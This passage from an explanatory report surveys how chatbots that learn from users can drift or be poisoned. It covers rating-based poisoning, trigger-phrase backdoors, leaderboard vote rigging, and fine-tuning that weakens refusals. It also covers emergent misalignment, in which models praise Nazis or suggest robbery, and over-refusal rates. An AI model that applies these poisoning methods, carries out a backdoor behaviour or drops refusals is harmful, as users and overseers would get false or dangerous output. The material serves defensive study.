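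Ferbach and colleagues prove that under these conditions the average reward rises to its maximum and differences in reward disappear. Including some old human data in every round keeps the model within a limited distance of that data and stops it from collapsing onto the favourites. This protection is less complete than it is against random loss. The model doesn't return to the original distribution, because users' selection keeps moving it away.

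The result depends on the preferences of the users who select the outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) adds malicious users to the same loop. The average reward still rises if these users tend to choose outputs that ordinary users also like, but it may fall if they tend to choose outputs that ordinary users dislike.

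Wei and Zhang tested this with an image model and simulated users who preferred some kinds of picture, most of all aeroplanes. Over ten rounds, an attack reversed 20% of the comparisons between pictures. When an algorithm chose which comparisons to reverse, the model ended up producing mostly the pictures that users liked least. Reversing comparisons at random did much less harm. Mixing in real photographs, the usual remedy for model collapse, didn't defend against the attack, because it moved the output towards the photographs rather than towards what users wanted. The experiments didn't include language models.

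Both papers hold ordinary users' preferences fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets them change as well, so that in each round users' tastes move part of the way towards the model's average output. Without outside data, almost any kind of output that starts with a large enough lead can become the only kind the model produces and the kind users prefer. The researchers call this "winner lock-in". If each round includes enough fixed reference data, the system instead reaches the same balance wherever it starts.

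The amount of reference data needed may be large. The sensitivity bound used in the proof guarantees a single balance only if user-selected outputs make up less than a sixth of the training data, even when users are barely selective. Less reference data may well be sufficient in practice. Experiments with image models and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, agreed with the theory, but the changing preferences came from the theory's equations, not from real people.

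### Could chatbots narrow what people believe?

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a similar process could entrench false beliefs across a population. A chatbot learns a belief from its users and repeats it to them. The users take the repetition as independent confirmation and become more confident. The next round of training picks up their greater confidence, so both the users and the chatbot count the same evidence twice.

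In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy but unbiased measurements of it. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own belief. If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

the group becomes confident in a wrong answer. At or below this threshold, it finds the right one. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross it.

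Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each voice in a huge group less weight than they would give a friend, so the threshold may be harder to reach with millions of users than it seems. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than its users.

Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people and an authority they repeatedly consulted. The authority knew only what the group believed. On all four topics, including population decline and campaign finance law, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. The simulated people were told to trust the authority and had no new evidence, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism more than it tests whether real people would behave this way.

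The nearest thing to a measurement in real use comes from the WildChat logs, which Qiu and colleagues used to track the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' own messages over about a year. Variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The researchers then looked for sudden changes in the trend when a new version of either model replaced the old one. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates they could examine. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

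Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, so a drop after an update doesn't show that the new version had learned its users' beliefs and repeated them back. The cause also need not involve training. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes the training loop from a social one, in which people adopt a chatbot's language and pass it on. The social loop can change how a community writes without any retraining.

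The effect of chatbots on individuals is better established. Wei, Xie and colleagues cite experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions and AI help made their creative work more alike. Convergence isn't always harmful, though. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment made people's choices more alike but also more accurate where a correct answer existed.

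Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could get better evidence by randomly assigning users to different versions of a model, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's replies. To test the complete loop, a company would have to retrain separate copies of a model for several rounds, each on data from its own group of users, and then compare the groups' beliefs.

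## Can a few malicious users poison the model for everyone?

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. It soon began posting offensive messages. According to the AI Incident Database, Microsoft suspended Tay's account within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets. People often cite Tay as proof that a chatbot which learns from the public will learn the public's worst behavior.

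Microsoft's Tay shows how quickly an organised group will attack a public chatbot, but it isn't a confirmed case of feedback poisoning, in which people give ratings or prompts in bad faith so that training changes the model for others. Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". The company said that it had built filters and stress-tested Tay with a small group of users, and that the attackers had exploited a specific vulnerability, which it didn't describe (The Next Web, 2016). Many people believed that users had told Tay to repeat phrases and that Tay had then added them to its vocabulary, but PCWorld noted that Lee hadn't explained how the attack worked. Even if they were right, training may not have changed the model, because a program can repeat phrases on request and store them for reuse without any change to a model's weights.

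### What an ordinary user controls

Someone with access to a company's training data could write a complete false example, with a question, an answer and a label marking the answer as good. If a training record consists of a prompt, a response and a rating, an ordinary user controls only the prompt and the rating, because the model writes the response. The user also can't alter other people's ratings or see which records the developer keeps.

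Hillel and colleagues point out that developers have had other reasons to think ratings are fairly safe. Millions of honest ratings should dilute a few dishonest ones, and many researchers thought that preference training changed a model's tone and style but not its knowledge. The team tested these assumptions with a simulated attacker who could only write prompts and rate the replies.

### From a chance answer to a lasting preference

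The attack exploits the randomness in a model's output. The attacker writes prompts that make the model about equally likely to give an ordinary answer or a false one, then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the ordinary ones. Training on these ratings makes the false answer more likely. Because all users share the same weights, some of this change can carry over to the answers other people get when they ask a plain question about the subject.

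The even odds matter, as a simplified calculation shows. Let p be the probability of the false answer. Suppose training uses the policy gradient method that Cursor described for Tab, with a reward of 1 for an approved answer and −1 for a rejected one. The average push on the log-odds of the false answer, log[p/(1 − p)], is then

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The first term comes from approving false answers and the second from rejecting ordinary ones. The push is strongest when p is one half, and about 25 times weaker when p is 1%. If the false answer almost never appears, the attacker has almost nothing to approve, and if it always appears, training can't make it more common. Hillel and colleagues trained with KTO, which weights examples differently, but they aimed for a p near one half for the same reason.

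Getting a model to produce the false answer wasn't difficult. Of two models with 7 billion weights each, Qwen 2.5 did so 47% of the time, and Zephyr did so 68% of the time, sometimes with extra text around the answer. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 did so in 43% of attempts. That test covers only this first step, since the researchers couldn't train GPT-5 on the resulting ratings.

### What the ratings changed

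For the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated examples. The attacker's ratings accounted for 200 of these (10%), and the rest came from a public dataset of ratings on general subjects. A script assembled the attacker's records, so the experiments didn't involve a live product or real accounts.

The researchers tried to teach the model that an invented animal called a "wag" lives in the African jungle. They also tried to teach it false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and a habit of writing insecure code that turns off the check on a website's identity, which can let an eavesdropper intercept the data. They then tested the model without the attacker's special prompts, first by asking it to choose between a true and a false answer (or secure and insecure code), and then by letting it answer freely.

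| What the attacker promoted | Chosen before training | Chosen after training | Free answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% | 51–65% | Almost unaffected |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Almost unaffected |
| Insecure code | – | 53% | 60% |

The higher figure for the invented animal came from prompts that also contained the question the attacker wanted to influence. Including the question probably helped the model connect it with the false answer.

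Scores on a short general-knowledge benchmark hardly changed, so a developer who compared only the capabilities of the new and old checkpoints would have found nothing wrong.

The insecure code is the most worrying result because the model produced it when writing programs freely, as a coding assistant does. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than making it contradict what it has learned. If that is right, attackers would have more success influencing a model's choices between familiar options, such as which software library to recommend, than teaching it false facts.

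### Where the attack was weak

For the invented animal and the financial news, the model rarely wrote a false statement, even when it chose that statement from a pair. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with attackers supplying 10%, 30% or 40%. Even after the largest of these attacks, with 2,000 poisoned examples, the model still gave its original kind of answer when it could answer freely. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of the free answers contained the false claim, but one user among many would not supply half of all the feedback.

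A multiple-choice test can exaggerate the effect because it measures only which of two statements the model is more likely to produce. Suppose a model answers a question with a particular true sentence 2% of the time and a false one 0.1% of the time, and phrases its answer in other ways the rest of the time. If training makes the false sentence 30 times as likely, the model will choose it over the true one on the test, but will still write it in only 3% of free answers.

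The attack also had a much smaller effect when the researchers replaced KTO with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. With 200 poisoned pairs out of 2,000, the model chose the false claim about 11% of the time (the paper's wording could also mean a rise of 11 percentage points) and wrote it in 5% of free answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO result, but it is far below 51–65%. The DPO result still shows that the attack isn't completely specific to KTO.

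*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap in a later experiment, which used DPO training in which 10% of the pairs favoured answers hostile to AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned to rank the hostile answers higher, but this preference carried over only partly to what they wrote. One possible reason is that DPO rewards a larger difference in likelihood between the two answers in a pair. Training can achieve this by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the attacker's answer common.

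This is limited reassurance for chatbot companies, because a thumbs-up on a single answer suits KTO better than DPO.

### Do honest users dilute the attackers?

If 100 attackers and 10,000 honest people rated the same false answer about wags, the attackers would supply about 1% of the ratings and have little influence on the average. But people who rate a chatbot mostly rate different answers, and an honest thumbs-up on a soup recipe gives the model no information about wags.

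To test whether clean data would dilute the attack, Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples from the false financial news experiment with 10,000 clean ones. The model still chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. Across their experiments, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They suggest that clean examples don't cancel the attack because they push the model in unrelated directions, while the poisoned ones all push it in the same direction.

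The clean examples were general ratings that never contradicted the false news, so the experiment shows only that honest ratings on other subjects offer little protection. It doesn't test what happens when honest users see the false claim and click thumbs-down. The 73% figure comes from the two-way choice, and the same claims hardly appeared in free answers.

The best-known evidence against dilution comes from an earlier stage of training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Each document began with normal text, followed by the trigger phrase and then gibberish.

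The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The 13-billion-weight model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Larger models learn more from each example, which may explain why the extra clean text didn't protect them.

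Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

Some attacks need more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion weights, testing a backdoor meant to make an AI agent use its tools in ways the user hadn't asked for. No attack with fewer than 750 poisoned examples worked, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Close to that threshold, a run's random starting conditions decided whether the attack worked. These results support the idea that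 the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but they also suggest that the number needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn.

Clean data can help an attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples that failed to install a backdoor on its own could succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task in the same format. The poisoned examples alone are ambiguous, because they are consistent with behaving badly all the time or only when the trigger appears. The clean examples rule out the first possibility by showing normal behaviour without the trigger.

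Other results are less favourable to attackers. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), when poisoned text made up 0.01% or 0.0005% of the pretraining data, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the later stages of training. Each of these results comes from a single run. *PoisonBench* (2024), which tested preference training on 21 models, found that an attack's effect grew with the logarithm of the poisoned share. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that only the number of poisoned examples matters, because in a dataset of fixed size, doubling the share also doubles the number. An experiment has to vary the amount of clean data separately to tell the two apart, and Souly and colleagues point out that earlier work on poisoning in post-training didn't do this.

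Mathematical results are also mixed. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds false preferences to a dataset may need many of them. It also cites an attack that succeeds by reversing a small, carefully chosen set of existing preferences. Ordinary users can add ratings but can't reverse anyone else's, so the first result fits their situation better.

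### What would 250 ratings do in a live product?

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users who each send ten messages a day, and users rate 0.1% of the replies. The company then receives ten million ratings a day. If an attack's success depends on the number of malicious ratings, 250 might be enough, which is 0.0025% of one day's ratings. If it depends on their share of the data and the attacker needs 1%, the attack would take 100,000 ratings a day, or 400 times as many.

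The studies by Hillel and colleagues and by Souly and colleagues don't settle which figure is closer. Hillel's attackers could do only what ordinary users can, but the study tested at most 100 clean examples for each poisoned one, whereas the ratio here would be 40,000 to one. Souly's study diluted the poisoned data far more, but the attacker could write whole documents, including the harmful output, and the trigger was a phrase that never appeared in clean text. By contrast, someone rating a chatbot usually wants to influence its answers to normal questions, which honest users also ask and rate.

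The number of honest ratings on the same subject is therefore more informative than the total. If one rating in a million concerns an obscure company, the chatbot receives about ten honest ratings on it each day, and 250 false ones would make up 96% of the ratings on that company. If one rating in a hundred concerns Python programming, the same 250 would be added to 100,000 honest ones. Rare subjects are probably more vulnerable to poisoning, although Hillel's results suggest that invented facts are also the hardest thing to make a model write.

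The developer also decides how many ratings to use. If a developer drew a million ratings at random from a single day's ten million, about 25 of the attacker's 250 would remain. If it drew the million from 75 days of ratings, roughly the interval between GPT-4o's major updates, it would probably pick none of the 250. The attacker would need to submit nearly 190,000 ratings to get 250 into that sample. If only the number of malicious ratings matters, discarding ratings at random protects a model better than adding honest ones. The protection is weaker when the sample isn't random. Oversampling approved answers, as Meta did with hearts, could favour an attacker who mostly gives approval.

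Limiting how much each user can contribute also helps, but less than it might seem. OpenAI limited each user's contribution to InstructGPT to 200 prompts, the same as the number of poisoned examples in Hillel's main experiments, so one user could have supplied them all. The 5,000 examples that affected free answers would have needed 25 accounts.

Ratings also usually have less influence in a product than in Hillel's pipeline, which trained the model on them directly. In the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added thumbs ratings to its other reward signals. With such a mix, the extra approval a false claim got from users would have to outweigh any reward it lost for being incorrect. Attackers might find it easier to teach the model to disable a security check than to repeat false news, because a program with the check turned off still runs and may pass every test.

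Some training doesn't use ratings. When a model trains on mathematics or programming problems and a program checks the answers, users have no preference labels to falsify, as *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out. This protects only the part of training that has checkable answers. Cursor's Composer, for example, also learned from users' reactions, which people can fake.

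Hillel and colleagues say they couldn't evaluate the safeguards in commercial systems and that they contacted major AI companies about the attack. No company appears to have published a test of the attack on its own pipeline. A company could run a simple test by adding a known number of false ratings to a copy of its real data, training a checkpoint that nobody outside the company will use, and checking whether the false claim appears in the checkpoint's free-form answers.

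### Poisoning through prompts alone

An attacker may be able to poison a model without rating any responses, because developers often reuse people's prompts in reinforcement learning. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who contributes only prompts to this process.

The malicious prompts exploit mistakes in the reward model. One method searches for prompts that lead to toxic responses the reward model scores highly. The other adds optimised text to a prompt to steer what the model writes. In both cases, training reinforces the toxic response, and the attacker ties the effect to a particular word. When such prompts made up 1% of the data, responses to prompts containing that word became up to twice as toxic.

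Removing thumbs ratings from training would therefore not stop every attack. Chen and colleagues call hidden compromise "potentially inevitable" whenever training uses people's prompts, but their result doesn't establish that for a large product. "Up to twice" describes the most successful case, and if the attack depends on its share of the data, an attacker would have to send 1% of all prompts. At the ten billion prompts a day given above, that is 100 million a day.

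### Does frequent updating make poisoning easier?

A model that learns continually gives an attacker more opportunities. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, studied systems that learn a series of tasks without keeping examples from earlier ones. Their attacker could corrupt one task's data but had no access to the model or to other tasks' data. Ordinary image corruptions were enough to make the system worse at tasks it had already learned and less able to learn new ones.

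This kind of attack is cruder than Hillel's because it damages performance in general instead of promoting a chosen answer. The experiments didn't involve chatbots, but they show that one bad batch can do harm beyond its own subject. A system that keeps no old examples is particularly vulnerable because it can't use them to correct the damage. Companies that update chatbots, though, can usually keep their old data and checkpoints.

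Later training can also weaken an attack. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a poisoned model on clean text, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German gradually became less reliable. The speed of this decline depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. They didn't test whether the backdoors in their pretraining experiments would survive the usual training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

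A fast feedback loop would let the attacker adjust the attack as it runs. If the model gets a new checkpoint every few hours, the attacker can ask it the target question after each update and see whether the answer has changed. With months between updates, the attacker has to send all the ratings without knowing whether any of them work. The attack may also become easier over time, because once the false answer starts to appear in normal conversations, the attacker can approve it there and no longer needs special prompts. These are still inferences from how the attack works. Hillel and colleagues trained their models in a single round, and nobody appears to have run the attack against a language model over repeated live updates.

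### Spam filters and fake accounts

Email providers have dealt with false ratings for much longer than chatbot companies. *The War Against Spam*, by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail used clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam", along with automatic classification, to keep a reputation score for each sender. The scores could change quickly, so this was an early form of online learning from users.

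Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", according to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018). Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, doesn't say how much these attempts affected the filter.

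In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, useless. They also designed a narrower attack that stopped a victim from receiving particular emails. SpamBayes was far simpler than a language model, and this was an experiment rather than an attack on real users, but it shows that concern about a few malicious users predates chatbots.

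Honest users didn't always offer much protection, because many of them seldom or never used the spam buttons, as Taylor and colleagues complain. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam reported it, a careless training process could count the unreported copies as legitimate mail. Chatbots have a similar problem, since people rate so few answers that a false one could appear many times before anyone clicks thumbs-down.

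The number of attackers is also hard to measure, because one person can control many accounts. Spammers used programs to create thousands of Google accounts. When Google required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, the spammers sent the images to people, some of whom were paid and others who thought they were solving a puzzle to get into another website. Bursztein describes underground forums that sold accounts and internet addresses, and says that limits on how much each account could do had helped create that market. A limit of 200 ratings per account therefore makes an attack more expensive but not impossible.

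Attackers don't always want money. In 2017, a group from the online forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein concludes that designers should expect people to use any feedback mechanism to attack legitimate users and content.

### Rigging a chatbot leaderboard

The closest precedent for false ratings comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, as many reward models do.

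The anonymity is supposed to stop people from voting for a favourite. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers got around it with a simple classifier that used the words in an answer to tell whether it came from a particular model. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier was more than 95% accurate. The researchers then used past votes to simulate an attacker who voted only when the target model appeared.

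| Model and move | Existing votes | False votes needed | Prompts the attacker must send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o mini, 4th to 1st | 19,307 | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The attacker has to send so many prompts because the site chooses models at random and seldom picks the target. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a way to waste fewer prompts. The attacker also votes when two other models appear, which can move the target up or down because the site ranks all the models together. In a simulation built on about 1.7 million real votes, this method improved a model's position with only hundreds of new votes.

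The top of a ranking can be fragile even without an attack. Huang (2026) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena. That was 2 votes out of 57,477, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to carefully written questions, changing the top model required removing 2.74% of the judgments.

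These figures don't apply directly to a model's weights. A few votes can reverse the order of two nearly tied models without changing either score by much, whereas a false claim has to become much more likely before a chatbot writes it. The figures are more relevant to A/B tests. If a company releases whichever of two checkpoints gets more approval, a few hundred false ratings might decide a close result, provided the attackers can tell which version they are using.

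All the leaderboard attacks were simulations. When the first of these studies came out in January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking. The site already had bot protection, limits on voting speed and a way to detect malicious users, and its operators were adding a login and another CAPTCHA.

### Has it happened to a live chatbot?

No company appears to have confirmed a case in 2025 or 2026 in which false ratings changed what a live chatbot told other people. The confirmed incidents used other methods. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes r/poison, a Reddit group created in January 2026 that had 46,000 followers by August. Such groups publish false stories written like personal experiences, which AI systems are particularly likely to pick up. They once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump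 had died of rabies.

That attack used web posts and needed no ratings. It may not have changed any weights either, since AI search summaries usually draw on pages that the software retrieves when someone asks a question. Posting is a much easier way to get a chatbot to repeat a falsehood. A post can take effect as soon as a search engine finds it, while a false rating has to get through the developer's filters and sampling and influence a reward model, and even then it has no effect until the next release.

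The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that ratings are safe. A successful attack would look like an ordinary mistake by the chatbot, and the person who noticed it could not trace it to a group of accounts. The company could investigate only if it had kept a record of which ratings went into each checkpoint, and it would have little reason to publish what it found.

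## Why can behaviour drift when nobody is attacking?

Honest data can also make a model worse. Training adjusts the weights to fit the latest examples, but the same weights hold older skills and safety training that those examples may not cover. This can cause drift, a gradual change in behaviour that nobody chose. Drift can happen even without the model-written training text that causes model collapse.

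### How new training overwrites old

A model with two weights, a and b, can show the problem. On an old task its output is a + b, and the right answer is 2. On a new task its output is a, and the right answer is 3. Both weights start at 1, so the model gets the old task right. Training on the new task alone raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1, because b has no effect on the new task. The model now outputs 4 on the old task. Changing b to −1 as well would have solved both tasks, but training could only have reached that value with data from the old task.

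This is catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing some old examples into the new training data.

New training can damage what a large model learned earlier, although with billions of weights it doesn't have to. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nothing keeps the weights that make a model safe separate from those that make it capable. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) therefore treats the loss of safety training as a continual-learning problem, in which later training changes weights that refusals depend on.

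### Harmless training, weaker refusals

The early evidence came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and then sent each model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 judged the replies on a five-point scale. The share that got the worst score rose every time:

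| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals in newer models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Training LoRA add-ons on 1,600 Alpaca examples weakened refusals in all seven models tested that way, usually by about 22 points, while mathematics problems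 and medical exam questions mostly did not weaken them. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the compliance rate by up to 26 points, so one safe update is weak evidence that the next similar one will be safe.

A product that keeps learning goes through many updates in a row. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained models on three harmless tasks one after another: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Averaged over all six possible orders, Llama-3-8B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 5.8% to 33.5%, and Mistral-7B's from 52.1% to 68.7%. The order made a large difference. Llama complied with 10.4% of harmful requests after learning only the science questions, but with 47.7% on average when it learned them after the other two tasks. A developer who tested each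 task's effect on a fresh copy of the model would have missed much of the damage.

After training, Llama also refused 12% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, down from 72% before. Many users would have seen that as an improvement.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used replay to reduce harmful compliance, mixing 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000 training examples. Most paired a harmful request with a refusal, and the rest paired a harmless request with a helpful answer. Harmful compliance fell to about 1% in both models, but Mistral then refused 66% of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 13% originally. A gentler method used the same 500 examples but trained the model to match the original model's output probabilities on them. It kept refusals of both harmful and harmless requests close to their original levels, so Mistral still complied with 47% of harmful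 requests. Scores on the three tasks were similar whichever method the researchers used, so a test of task performance alone would not have detected the weakened safety behaviour or the extra refusals of harmless requests after replay.

### Has the model forgotten what is harmful?

Weaker refusals could mean that a model no longer recognises harmful requests, or that it recognises them and answers anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

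At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the last position before the model starts its answer, the typical gap between the two kinds of request had shrunk to 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. Cao and colleagues caution that finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Their probes were also less accurate on requests from other sources.

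The model seems to keep the knowledge but lose part of the link between recognising harm and declining to help, so "forgetting" is a slightly misleading word for what happens to refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) makes a similar argument and suggests that this is why refusals are fairly easy to restore.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that teaching a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can make it answer harmful ones as well. This can happen if the change is large and no superficial cue sets the harmless requests apart.

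### How honest users could wear down refusals

Users complain about unnecessary refusals. The Oxford initiative illustrates the danger of learning from these complaints with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, which updates its weights as people use it. CodeBot refuses to explain a security flaw, and the user replies that they are a security professional testing a client's system. Such claims are often true. If training rewards satisfied users, CodeBot learns that people who object to a refusal are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less often. Because all users share the same weights, it also refuses less often when the person objecting is lying.

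A made-up scoring rule shows how the threshold for answering a risky request can move. Suppose a refusal scores 0, while an answer earns 1 point for user approval and loses 50q points for safety, where q is the chance that the person will misuse it. Answering scores higher than refusing whenever q is below 2%. If the developer doubles the weight on approval, the threshold rises to 4%, and a request with a 3% chance of misuse now gets an answer, whoever sends it. More ratings won't correct this, because someone planning a crime is as pleased with a useful answer as anyone else, and the victims don't rate it.

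CodeBot is hypothetical, and no company seems to have published measurements of refusals eroding in this way. But there is evidence for parts of the story. Meta's users rarely gave hearts to refusals, even valid ones, and training on hearts slightly increased safety violations. However, refusals made up under 3% of responses in the chat logs that Liu and colleagues studied, which limits how much feedback they attract. Some erosion would also be welcome in a model that refuses 72% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but it is difficult to achieve this without also eroding valid refusals.

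### Does learning from live use forget less?

Most of these experiments trained models to copy example answers, whereas Cursor's loop had the advantage of using reinforcement learning on the model's own recent output.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) explain why in *RL's Razor*, using a small network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone, this time to tell even from odd. The network still answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. Training it to copy example labels forced it to learn an arbitrary choice among the correct digits. Reinforcement learning let it keep to correct answers it already tended to give, and it forgot less about clothing.

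How much a model forgot depended closely on

E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

averaged over prompts from the new task. This measures how far the trained model π has moved from the original π₀. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in language models with 3 billion weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the copying method the correct labels closest to the network's original behaviour, it forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. The advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original model, which training on the model's own output tends to do.

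In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with models of up to 8 billion weights. Their measures of forgetting included two safety tests. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks with checkable answers left safety guardrails intact. On-policy data also improves replay. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), replaying a model's own outputs reduced one model's average performance drop on earlier tasks from 13.9 points to 0.65.

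These results are reassuring about accidental damage, but they don't cover rewards that favour the wrong behaviour. Rewards based on user reactions, unlike those from a program that checks sums, can penalise refusals because users mind being refused. Small changes can also accumulate over many updates, and a loop that produces a checkpoint every five hours produces about 1,750 a year.

### When a narrow lesson changes behaviour broadly

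Besides making a model forget, training can teach it a broad bad habit from narrow examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning about it. The model then sometimes praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's.

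The effect isn't specific to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, by rewarding o3-mini for wrong answers.

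Researchers found an activation pattern inside GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned versions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four openly available models and linked them to web text about villains and domination. This suggests that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens a type of character the model had already learned from web text, rather than teaching it each kind of misconduct separately.

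However, the low rates of misalignment in some studies need careful interpretation. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, trained models on harmless but unusual preferences, either aesthetic or scatological. The standard test classed 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned, about the same as the 4.0% another study had reported for insecure code. Either harmless data can also cause misalignment, or a rate of a few per cent partly reflects the test's sensitivity to any unusual training.

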